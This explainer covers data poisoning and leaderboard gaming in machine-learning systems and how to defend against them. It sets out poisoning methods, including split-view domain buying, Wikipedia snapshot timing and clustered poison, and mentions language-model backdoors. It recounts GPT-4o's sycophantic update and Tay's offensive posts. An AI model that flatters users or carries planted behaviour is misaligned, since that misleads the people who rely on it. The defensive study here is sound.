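| Some companies' models appeared far more often, in up to 34% of a day's battles against 3.3% for the startup Reka | The best models appear more often to give visitors a better experience | Whether this is fair, since more battles also bring a developer more data |
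| Training on Arena data improved results by 112% | The test used ArenaHard, 500 fixed questions with an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Whether the gain would carry over to Arena. Nobody tested this on the live site |

In the last experiment, the share of battles won rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the fine-tuning examples. Singh and colleagues argue that ArenaHard results track Arena rankings, with a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena-style questions, so the experiment is better evidence of tuning to a test than of a gain on the live leaderboard.

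LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, and that any large gain had to come from a better model. It promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list named only 47. LMArena did not accept their main recommendation, to publish every score and let no one withdraw a score.

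### Changes to the rules since

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes that make manipulation harder. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and for prompts meant to reveal a model's identity. It also began giving less weight to pairs of models that are compared often. In September 2025 it added a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns and began labeling scores from private tests "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes.

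Arena's rules, updated in April (Arena, 2026), explicitly allow any developer to test several versions before release. For models with early public access on Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model.

Developers can still withdraw a private version and keep its score secret, and the rules set no fixed limit on how many they may test. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, although it says it usually collects more. LMArena's 11-point estimate assumed 3,000 votes. With 1,000, the same calculation would give about 19 points, so the "preliminary" label matters most for models that Arena lists early.

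Arena has also found unintended biases. When it turned some ordinary chats into battles in 2026, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### Winning votes with style

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes its answers as expressive and full of emojis, unlike those of the version Meta released publicly. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, the public version did significantly worse.

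Like the formula for learning from thumbs-up votes, Bradley–Terry scoring has no term for whether an answer is true. Voters often can't tell whether it is, especially if they asked because they didn't know. Suppose they can check the facts in 40% of battles, and model A, which is more accurate but plainer, wins 60% of those. In the other battles, voters go by style and A wins only 35%. A then wins 0.4 · 60% + 0.6 · 35% = 45% of all battles, which puts it 35 rating points below its less accurate rival.

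A developer who keeps the version with the most votes may therefore unintentionally select for charm. The platform can correct for features it measures, such as answer length, by including them in its statistical model. But flattery and unjustified confidence are hard to measure. Correcting for length may also penalise a model for being thorough, since some questions need a long answer.

Arena now also ranks AI agents by what happens during their work, but these measures can reward the wrong thing too. Its first "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit until Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

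### Questions to ask of any leaderboard

- How often would the higher-ranked model actually win? A lead of 5 points means 50.7% of battles, which is too small to justify a higher price.
- How many votes would have to be false or missing to reverse the order? If the votes are public, anyone can remove the most influential ones and recalculate.
- How many versions did the developer test, and who can see the scores of the rejected ones?
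- How many of the votes came after release? If the score changed a lot as they arrived, the launch score was probably inflated.
- Is the tested model the one on sale, with the same settings and hidden instructions?
- Could the judges recognise a wrong answer? For medical, legal or programming work, a small test that experts mark may be more useful than a million votes from the public.
- Can outsiders recalculate the ranking from published data, and does the operator earn money from the companies it ranks?
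- Does the order hold on private tasks from the buyer's own work? A developer can't have tuned its model to questions it has never seen.

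## Auditing data before the model learns from it

The operator of a learning system can inspect incoming data before it affects the model. The American standards institute's classification of attacks (NIST, 2025) notes that poisoning which damages a whole model usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. But those figures are available only after the model has been trained, and an attack on one narrow target may not show up in them.

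The six steps below run roughly from least to most effort, and the later ones depend on records from the first. They should cover every new batch of data as well as the original dataset. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, advises applying the same security standards to user feedback as to training data.

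### Step 1: record where each item came from and when

For each item, the operator should store who supplied it, when it arrived, where it came from, and who or what labelled it. It is also useful to store which version of the filter accepted it, because each batch in a gradual attack passes the filter in use at the time, and the batches look suspicious only when viewed in sequence.

The record should include a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the data. Changing a single letter produces a different code, so anyone can later check whether the data has changed. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't alter old ones.

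Hashes stop a cheap attack on collections such as COYO-700M, which link to images on other people's websites. When a site lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different content at the old address. Engineers call this split-view poisoning, because later users download different content from what the curator saw. According to the guidance, buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. If the curator publishes a hash for each item, users can discard any download that doesn't match. They will also lose some legitimate images, since a picture that a site has merely resized fails the same check.

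When data is collected can also matter. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month on a known schedule. A vandal can edit pages just before the copy, which then preserves the edits even if volunteers undo them an hour later. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. A developer who uses the copies could also skip any edit less than a week old, but this would also exclude recent honest updates.

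None of this reveals whether an item was false when it arrived. Ordinary web crawls don't even have a trusted original to hash, so the NSA suggests relying on agreement, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This is reasonable for well-covered subjects, but it may exclude true information about a new firm or in a small language, and someone who owns 50 domains may still get false information accepted. It would be better to count independent owners than pages.

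Detailed records also reduce contributors' privacy. A random identifier for each account is enough for the later steps, so the operator doesn't need to store names with the data.

### Step 2: limit how much one contributor can count

Bursztein advises operators to make sure a small group of users or network addresses can't supply a large fraction of the training data. He suggests capping the number of examples from each user, or giving a user's examples less weight as that user reports more. The table shows the total weight of one account's reports under a cap and under two kinds of decaying weight.

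| Reports from one account | No limit | Cap of 5 | Report number *k* counts 1/*k* | Each report counts half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The shop chatbot has 60 honest votes on whether a cleaning product is safe around pets. If an attacker casts 200 false votes from four accounts, a cap of five votes per account reduces them to 20, and their share of all votes falls from 77% to 25%. If the 200 false votes come from 200 accounts, the cap removes none of them.

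A cap still forces attackers to use more accounts. If an account could otherwise cast 50 votes, a cap of five means an attacker needs ten times as many accounts to cast the same number of votes. Bursztein observed that rate limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers, and caps create the same incentive.

Any limit on training data should apply to whatever the learning program counts. The SpamBayes attacker sent a few very long messages, so a cap on the number of messages would have done little. Operators can also cap the data they accept from each network address, but thousands of honest people at a university or on a mobile carrier may share one address.

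Bursztein also warns against giving too much weight to the mistakes that users report. These reports can show where the model went wrong, but false ones are the easiest thing for an attacker to submit.

Among honest users, a limit on each reporter's influence hurts diligent reporters most. A company's security team might report 1,000 phishing messages a month and count for no more than someone who reports five. The operator could raise the limit for reporters with a good record, but an attacker can build one by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks. It is safer to reserve higher limits for organisations whose identity the operator has checked separately.

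### Step 3: look for accounts that act together

An attacker with enough accounts can stay under every cap, so the operator also has to compare accounts with one another. The false "not spam" votes that Ramachandran and colleagues studied came from hijacked accounts. Such an account looks normal on its own because it belongs to a real person, often with years of ordinary mail, and because honest users also click "not spam" now and then.

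Existing clustering methods had another weakness. They were designed to find hijacked accounts that send spam, and an account that only votes gives them little data to analyze. The researchers' new method, which also used clustering, was nearly ten times as effective. It found the 1.1 million suspicious accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, explains why looking at groups works. A bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network, and spammers find this joint behaviour harder to change than the wording of a message. An operator could look for it with a simple procedure like this one, which is an illustration and not the researchers' own algorithm:

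1. For each account, list the senders whose mail it marked "not spam".
2. For each pair of accounts, divide the number of senders on both lists by the number on either. If one account voted for senders A, B, C and D and another for B, C, D and E, the result is 3/5, or 0.6.
3. Link every pair that scores above a limit, such as 0.5.
4. Examine the large linked groups, starting with those whose votes arrived within minutes of each other.

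Comparing every pair among 1.1 million accounts would take about 600 billion comparisons, so a large provider needs a shortcut. It could compare only accounts that voted for the same obscure sender, which also avoids linking the many honest people who move a popular newsletter out of the spam folder.

A careful attacker can avoid overlap by using each account only once, but then the accounts run out. If it takes 600 votes to repair a sender's reputation, an attacker with 10,000 accounts can repair only 16 senders' reputations before having to reuse any. So even when the method catches nobody, it can increase the number of accounts an attacker needs.

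If a false positive rate of 0.17% means that the method flags 0.17% of honest accounts, a provider with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them. Colleagues who all rescue the same company mailing from the spam folder, or fans of the same band, could easily look coordinated. The operator should therefore ignore the suspicious votes but leave the accounts open. Ignoring the votes does little harm to an honest user, and the owner of a hijacked account is a victim who needs help to get it back.

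### Step 4: test what the items do to the model

The previous steps look at who sent the data. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008, looks at what an item does to the model's errors. (NIST's classification expands the name as "Region of Non-Interest", but it describes the same method.) To test a message *Q*, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the mail already available for training.
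2. Train a filter on the 20 messages and count its errors on the 50.
3. Train another filter on the same 20 messages plus *Q*, and count again.
4. Repeat with four more random draws, and average the change in errors.
5. Reject *Q* if the average increase is above a set limit.

As a formula, with *T* for the training messages and *V* for the test messages in each draw:

impact of *Q* = average of [ errors on *V* after training on *T* and *Q* − errors on *V* after training on *T* ]

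The small training sets make the test sensitive. One message among 21 has a visible effect, while one among 10,000 would hardly matter.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. On average, every attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, out of about 25 in each test set. No ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional errors, so any threshold between those two numbers separated the groups perfectly.

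This is a good result, but the experiment was small, and zero mistakes in 120 tries is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 2.5%. The harmless messages were also all spam, so the experiment doesn't show how often RONI would reject unusual legitimate mail, such as a message in a second language.

The focused attack got past RONI because it targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. The test sets contain past mail, so they may hold nothing that resembles the target. In the earlier example, only 0.2% of legitimate messages contained the rare word. Five test sets together hold about 125 legitimate messages, and there is a 78% chance that none of them contains the word.

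Testing one item at a time can also miss an attack spread across many messages. A single attack message raises the rare word's raw spam score from 0 to 0.09, which would hardly change any verdict, so each of 101 such messages could pass the test even though together they raise the score to 0.91.

The operator can partly fix this by testing items in groups, such as everything from one source or from one of the clusters in step 3. The test cases should include new products, small firms, and any topic with little honest data, since these are likely targets. The training set should also include the usual clean data, because a poisoned batch can look harmless on its own. Group tests can lead the operator to throw out honest people's data because it was grouped with manipulated data, so a person should look at each group before it is removed.

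Testing 10,000 messages individually takes about 50,000 small training runs. That many runs would be quick for a filter that counts words but infeasible for a large language model. A developer can test groups of messages on a much smaller model, but the results may not hold for the large one.

### Step 5: discard outliers, or use estimates that outliers can't move

Poisoned data have to differ from honest data somehow, or the model would learn nothing new from them, so it seems natural to discard whatever looks most unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Each removed the most unusual 5% of the training data in each class (spam and legitimate mail, for example).

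| What the filter discards | How the poison got past it |
|---|---|
| Items far from the average of their class | The attacker searched only among points within the permitted distance |
| Items far from their class average along the line that joins the two averages | The same |
| Items that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many poisoned items in one place gave the model a reason to fit them |
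| Items that the main directions of variation explain poorly | The cluster pulled those directions towards itself |
| Items far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poisoned items were each other's neighbours |

A few similar items can change what the last three filters treat as normal, so the attacker puts the poison in a tight cluster. The first two filters are harder to shift, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. Against those, the attacker searches for the most damaging points that stay within the filter's limits.

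Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating poisoned data in a few places needn't weaken an attack on two common kinds of simple classifier. If the permitted region has no dents or holes and stays fixed, copies of just two points, one in each class, can do anything that the same number of scattered points could.

In one set of attacks, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. The Enron set had 4,137 training messages, so 3% is about 124 poisoned messages. If they all pass a screening step that discards 5% of the combined set, that step removes about 213 messages, none of them poisoned.

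The same approach barely affected a program that tells handwritten ones from sevens. The two digits are easy to separate, and the dataset had 13,007 images with 784 measurements each. The Enron set, by contrast, had more distinct words than messages. A likely explanation is that an attacker has more room when there are many measurements and few examples, but the results varied a lot between datasets, and the researchers don't claim to have settled why.

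Koh and colleagues gave the attacker more information than real attackers usually have, including the honest training data, the test data and the training procedure. The older attacks the researchers tested all failed against the filters, so outlier removal does stop attackers who haven't planned for it.

The filters also worked without human review. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts, which need not form grammatical sentences, so a human reader might notice them. If 124 of 4,261 messages are poisoned, someone who reads 100 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A small operator can do that in an hour, but the same check is hopeless against 250 poisoned documents in a web-sized collection.

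Removing exact duplicates doesn't stop a clustered attack, because the attacker can add a little random variation. NIST describes a real case at VirusTotal, a service that pools files for virus detection, where someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family and caused it to be misclassified. The NSA recommends a looser search for near-duplicates, which would force the attacker to spread out the poisoned samples and make them easier for the nearest-neighbour filter to catch.

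Every outlier filter is most likely to wrongly remove data from honest people who are unusual, such as speakers of a dialect or the first customers of a new product. The operator can instead keep all the data and use medians, as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic, so that a minority of extreme values has little effect. NIST also lists the option of training several models on different parts of the data and having them vote on which items are abnormal. A cluster of poisoned items in one part then can't make every model treat those items as normal.

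No filter of this kind stops every attack. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy. It also cites a proof that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

### Step 6: train so that a few items can't decide the answer

Some poison will get through, so the last step limits what it can do. NIST lists several methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data among many models. With 100 models it works as follows:

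1. A fixed rule, such as one that uses the item's hash, assigns each item to one of 100 groups.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each group.
3. All 100 models vote on each new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose 70 models vote "spam" and 30 vote "not spam". Each poisoned item lands in one group, so at worst it changes one model's vote, which takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the other. Nineteen poisoned items can bring the result to 51 against 49. It takes a twentieth to produce a tie. Up to 19 added items therefore can't change the answer, whatever they contain. In general:

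safe number of added items = (*a* − *b* − 1) / 2, rounded down

where *a* is the number of votes for the winner and *b* is the number for the runner-up. Here that is (70 − 30 − 1) / 2 = 19.5, or 19. If the attacker can alter existing items, the safe number is only nine, because an altered item may leave one group and enter another.

The guarantee holds only if the rule assigns each item without regard to the others. Otherwise, one new item could reshuffle the rest. The models also can't share any component trained on untrusted data. If all 100 start from the same poisoned language model, their votes aren't independent and the guarantee fails. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models for a similar reason, but this helps little if they all train on the same poisoned data.

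The method reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only 1% of the data. The size of the loss depends on the task, so an operator has to measure it. If a filter's error rate halves each time its training data quadruples, a model trained on a hundredth of the data would make ten times as many errors, say 10% instead of 1%. Voting corrects mistakes that the models make independently, but not those they all make because they had too few examples.

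The loss is greatest for rare subjects. If only ten legitimate messages contain a certain surname, at least 90 of the 100 models train on none of them and so have no evidence that the name is harmless. Using fewer groups would reduce this problem but weaken the guarantee. With 20 models, even a unanimous vote is safe against only nine added items.

The number of poisoned items this method can tolerate is also small compared with known attacks. A unanimous vote of 100 models tolerates 49. A simple backdoor has been planted during pretraining with 250 documents, and tolerating that many would take at least 501 models in complete agreement. Nobody is likely to train 501 large language models for that purpose. The method suits decisions with a short list of possible answers, since it isn't obvious how models would vote on a paragraph of free text.

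An operator can strengthen the method by assigning contributors, rather than individual items, to groups. A 70-to-30 vote is then safe against 19 accounts, however many items each one submits. But 20 accounts at 15 cents each cost $3, so this helps only where accounts are expensive or the operator has verified them.

Methods that need less computation to limit the effect of each item can backfire. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises a model for relying too heavily on any one measurement, could leave the model more vulnerable because it became less able to fit the few poisoned points. Nelson and colleagues tried recalculating SpamBayes's cut-off scores from the data after an attack. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% of the mail poisoned it marked almost all real spam as "unsure". NIST also mentions differential privacy,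 which limits how much any single item can affect the trained model, again usually with some loss of accuracy.

### Web text and votes on chatbot answers

In its guidance, the NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. It asks developers to publish evidence that their filters work, and customers to review it. That evidence should include the rates at which both poisoned and honest pages pass the filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that only 5.5% of pages affected by planted comments passed the language and quality filters. If honest pages pass at the same rate, filtering makes the attacker post more but leaves the poisoned share of the data unchanged.

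Hillel and colleagues' attack on preference tuning is detectable because the attacker has to repeatedly ask the model to choose between a true and a false statement. An operator can group votes by prompt, count votes on close variants as coming from one contributor, and apply the caps from step 2. This would also reduce the influence of legitimate users, such as a teacher who writes true-or-false quizzes. Attackers can reword their prompts, so the operator should also check a sample of upvoted factual claims, especially on subjects with few votes. These checks are inferred from how the attack works, so an operator should test them on planted votes before relying on them.

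### Official advice to treat with care

The NSA's document is a sound guide to records and storage. Two of its other recommendations could mislead a defender.

One suggested defence is to add enough harmless data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided these are few. The language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little support for this. Extra clean text didn't stop Souly and colleagues' backdoor, and it strengthened the behaviour that Clarke and colleagues planted. More data can help if it concerns the attacker's exact target.

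The document also says that slow changes in a model are more likely to come from drift, meaning natural change in the data, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This may well be true in most cases, but investigating only abrupt changes would miss a patient attacker. The weekly 5% increases on the backbone network, for example, looked just like drift. The records from step 1 are a better guide to the cause than the speed of the change, because natural drift usually comes from many unrelated contributors.

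### Choosing steps for a small and a large system

The right choice depends on how many contributors there are, how well the operator knows them, and how long a model takes to train.

| Step | Small system, such as a company's own spam filter | Large system, such as a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Records | One table with contributor, time, source and hash | A signed ledger, with hash checks at every download |
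| Limits | A fixed cap for each employee or customer | Decaying weights by account, plus caps by network address and topic |
| Accounts acting together | Sort the reports by time and target, and read the list | Automatic clustering, which discounts votes but doesn't close accounts |
| Effect on the model | RONI on every item, if training takes seconds | Group tests on a small model, with likely targets among the test cases |
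| Outliers | A person reads flagged items and 100 random ones | Near-duplicate removal, then human checks on high-risk topics |
| Separate models | Seldom practical, since 5,000 items among 100 models leaves 50 each | Only for decisions with few possible answers, such as whether to block an account |

Both small and large operators should start with records and caps, because these require few resources and the other steps work poorly without them. After that, a small operator benefits most from reading the data. A large operator can't read enough of it and should focus on clustering, since anyone trying to influence a big system at its busiest points will need many accounts.

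Rejections of honest contributions add up across checks. If five checks each independently reject 1% of honest items, together they reject 4.9%. In practice, the same unusual contributors may fail several checks, so the operator should count rejections by language, region and account age, and let people appeal.

A colleague can test the audit by planting 100 harmless false items through different routes, some from one account and some from many, without telling the people who run the checks. The items that reach the training set show where to improve the audit over the next month.

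## Testing new versions, monitoring them and recovering

Some manipulated data will get through any audit, so the operator also has to check the model that learned from it. Before release, the operator compares the new version's outputs with known answers and with the outputs of older versions. After release, the operator looks for changes that these tests missed and keeps enough old models and data to undo them.

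### The reference set

A reference set, or golden set, is a fixed collection of hand-checked cases that every new version must handle correctly before release. Bursztein recommends a mix of known attacks and normal content representative of what the system receives.

Each topic that someone might want to manipulate needs its own pass mark, because an overall score can hide failures on a small topic. Suppose a shop's chatbot is tested on a reference set of 10,000 questions, of which 20 ask whether a cleaning product is safe around pets. A version that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right still scores 99.8%. Each topic also needs enough questions to catch less frequent errors. If a version gets 2% of a topic's questions wrong, a test of 20 random questions on that topic has a 33% chance of including at least one failure, and a test of 150 has a 95% chance.

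The test set should include unusual but honest cases, such as mail in a second language, to show whether the new version has started rejecting good contributions. It should also test the same fact in several ways, since Tian and Rizoiu's models sometimes answered a direct question about a fact correctly but still made wrong decisions that depended on it. The labels shouldn't come from user reports, because people who manipulate the reports would then also influence the test. The test cases must stay out of the training data, because a model can pass a test whose answers it has already learned.

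Even a good reference set can't contain a trigger that nobody knows about, so Souly and colleagues' backdoored models could have passed.

### Running the new version silently beside the old one

In a silent test, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, both versions process the same live traffic, but only the old version's decisions take effect. (CSO's *How data poisoning attacks corrupt machine learning models* (2021) uses the same term for a release to a small group of users, which is a different test.)

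An operator comparing two versions of a spam filter should group the messages on which they disagree by sender, topic, language and account age, and have someone read examples from the largest groups. A low overall rate of disagreement can include a large change for one sender. For example, suppose the versions disagree on 3,000 of a day's million messages, or 0.3%, and 900 of those 3,000 came from a domain that sent 1,000 messages that day. That domain accounts for 30% of the disagreements but only 0.1% of the traffic.

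A silent test can't show how people will react, because nobody sees the new version's output. Operators measure reactions with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them with the rest. The result usually depends on clicks and votes, so a bad version can score higher if those signals are misleading.

Bursztein also suggests backtesting, which means running the new version on past data. By then the operator often knows how those cases turned out, for example which messages were phishing. Backtesting makes the new version look better than it is if that version trained on the same data. It can also mislead if an older version of the filter labelled the archive, because the new version then scores well by repeating the old one's mistakes.

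### Small losses that add up

Many operators compare each new version only with the one it replaces, which can miss a gradual decline. If a filter's error rate rises by 1% in relative terms with every release, an alarm set to go off at a 2% relative rise over the previous version will never go off, however high the error rate gets.

| Release | Error rate | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the first version |
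|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.10% | 1% worse | 5% worse |
| 10 | 2.21% | 1% worse | 10% worse |
| 20 | 2.44% | 1% worse | 22% worse |
| 30 | 2.70% | 1% worse | 35% worse |

If the operator also compares each release with a frozen copy of the first version, an alarm set at 5% fires at the fifth release. This comparison needs many cases. On a reference set of 1,000, an error rate of 2% means 20 errors, and a 5% increase adds only one. On 100,000 archived messages, the same increase raises the count from 2,000 errors to 2,100, while chance typically changes each count by about 45.

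A frozen version also goes out of date. It has never trained on this year's spam, so almost any new version will beat it on this year's mail, even one an attacker has weakened. The fairest comparison uses cases whose correct answer hasn't changed. The operator will have to replace the frozen version eventually, but a person should first review how far the system has moved from it. If software replaces it automatically every month, a slow attack can get past this comparison just as it can get past a comparison with the last release.

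### What to watch after release

| What to monitor | Example | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Share of votes from accounts less than a month old | A campaign that the model hasn't learned from yet | Advertising also brings in new accounts |
| Feedback rates | "Not spam" clicks per 1,000 messages, by sender | A burst of votes that helps one party | The manipulators may be producing the numbers |
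| Outputs | Share of mail blocked, or how often a chatbot recommends each brand | A change in behaviour, whatever caused it | Seasons and news also change outputs |
| Outcomes | Refunds, fraud losses, or errors in a random sample that people check by hand | Harm that is hard to hide with false feedback | Results come late and in small numbers |

Feedback and outcomes are most useful together. If a product's rating goes up while refunds also go up, the rating is probably wrong.

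Anomaly detection can catch abuse that nobody planned for. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, Bursztein writes, people began mining cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers, using free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Google hadn't expected this on such a scale, but its existing anomaly detector picked it up because a machine's resource use changes drastically when it starts mining. This was a favourable case, since nobody can mine without using a lot of computing power, whereas other abuse, such as a false vote, can look exactly like honest use.

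### A cumulative test for small changes

Suppose users report an average of 2% of messages as spam each day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The filter then gets slightly worse, and the average rises to 2.1%. A common alarm fires when a day's rate is more than three standard deviations above normal, or 2.6% here. At the new average, that happens on 0.6% of days, so the alarm takes about 160 days to fire on average.

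A cumulative-sum test, or cusum, adds up the small daily excesses:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − 2.0 − 0.05)

Here *xₜ* is today's percentage and 2.0 is the normal level. The allowance of 0.05 is half the rise that the operator wants to catch, and it makes the sum *S* drift back down when nothing has changed. The sum can't go below 0, so a long run of good days doesn't delay the next alarm. The alarm fires when *S* reaches 1.0.

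If reports on the first four days are 2.3%, 1.9%, 2.2% and 2.0%, the sum after each day is 0.25, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20. None of those days is unusual, but the sum is a fifth of the way to the threshold. If reports stayed at 2.1%, the sum would rise by 0.05 a day and reach 1.0 after 20 days. With normal daily variation it takes about 17 days on average, because the sum can't fall below 0, so some low days lower it less than they otherwise would.

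With a threshold of 1.0, the test is fast but gives a false alarm about every 140 days. Raising the threshold to 1.6 makes false alarms as rare as those of the single-day alarm.

| Test | Average time to detect the rise | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any single day above 2.6% | 161 days | 741 days |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 1.0 | 17 days | 142 days |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 1.6 | 29 days | 737 days |

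The single-day alarm is still better for sudden jumps, so it makes sense to run both methods. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives figures for when both watch for changes in either direction. The single-day alarm takes 2.0 observations on average to detect a jump of three standard deviations, while a typical cusum takes 2.6.

All these figures assume that each day's variation is independent of the day before. If reports always rise on Mondays, or stay high for a week after a news event, there will be more false alarms. The normal level of 2.0 also has to stay fixed. If software recalculates it every month from recent data, a slow rise will become part of what counts as normal.

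### Why most alarms are false

An operator who runs the single-day test on 200 measures should expect a false alarm about every four days. False alarms are a worse problem for detectors that check individual accounts, because honest accounts vastly outnumber manipulative ones.

Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to manipulators. A detector flags 95% of the manipulators and 1% of the honest accounts:

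- manipulators flagged: 0.95 · 1,000 = 950
- honest accounts flagged: 0.01 · 999,000 = 9,990
- share of alarms that are correct: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

More than nine in ten alarms therefore concern honest people, although the detector sounds very accurate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 49%. Adding a second check instead would raise it to 81% if that check confirmed 90% of the flagged manipulators and only 2% of the flagged honest accounts, leaving 855 manipulators and about 200 honest people. This works only if the two checks rely on different evidence. If both mainly react to new accounts, they will make the same mistakes.

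Even the first detector is accurate enough for some purposes, such as filtering votes. Suppose each manipulator casts 50 votes and each honest account casts one, so false votes make up 4.8% of the total. Ignoring all votes from flagged accounts reduces the false share to 0.25% and discards just 1% of the honest votes. Closing those accounts would lock out nearly 10,000 innocent people. The operator should still check whose honest votes are being discarded, because they could include most of the votes in a small language.

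### Telling manipulation from real change

Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, told CSO that if performance falls dramatically after retraining, it probably doesn't matter at first whether the cause was an attack or a bad batch of data. He is right about the first few hours, since the operator should stop the new version either way. The cause matters afterwards, because the model should learn from a real change in customers' tastes but not from a campaign that imitates one.

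The most useful evidence about a change is usually who produced it. Bursztein describes a Massachusetts lottery in which players could make a profit whenever the jackpot passed $2 million and the lottery shared it out. A group from MIT once bought enough tickets to trigger the share-out three weeks early. The lottery noticed that very few retailers had sold these tickets, whereas a popular jackpot would have increased sales in most shops.

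An operator can also keep a panel of contributors whose identities it has verified, such as long-standing customers or paid raters. If the panel's opinions shift along with the public's, the change is probably real. A panel of 400 people can confirm a large shift but not a small one, because a result near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Another test is to retrain a copy of the model without the suspect group's data. If the change disappears, it depended on that group. The group may still be honest, since the first fans of a new band are also a small group with similar tastes. Someone therefore has to look at the accounts before deciding.

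### How much did Tay learn?

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to get smarter through conversation, and took it offline in less than a day. The evidence that Tay learned to be racist from Twitter users is weak, though many people remember it that way.

The Verge (2016) searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users, who could write "repeat after me" and have Tay post whatever came next. Other remarks were unprompted. When someone asked in an otherwise ordinary conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Tay might have picked this up from users that day or from the public data that Microsoft used to build it. Within the same 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism, which doesn't suggest that users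 had moved it steadily in one direction.

According to the Wikipedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, it isn't publicly known whether Tay's repeating of users' words was a built-in feature or something it had learned. Microsoft could have investigated by using a new account to ask the live version and a copy saved at launch the same questions. If only the live version gave offensive answers, it had learned them since launch, and rolling back would help. If both did, the fault was in the original model. If neither did, the offensive posts came from repetition, and removing that feature would fix the problem.

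Tay also posted too fast for people to check: 96,000 tweets in less than a day, an average of more than 4,000 an hour. Bursztein advises operators to have a way to delay or halt a system while they investigate, and to know in advance whom to call.

### GPT-4o: drift without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

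The model became more sycophantic after an update, although nobody had attacked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

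Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a system favour flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user votes score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user votes make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A second new signal with the same weight and the same scores as user votes would also be harmless on its own. With both in place, the main signal counts for only 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

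OpenAI's automated tests looked good but missed the problem, because none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in an A/B test also seemed to like the new version. That test measured thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably favoured the same agreeable answers that training had rewarded, and a test based on the training signal can't show that the signal is misleading.

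Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

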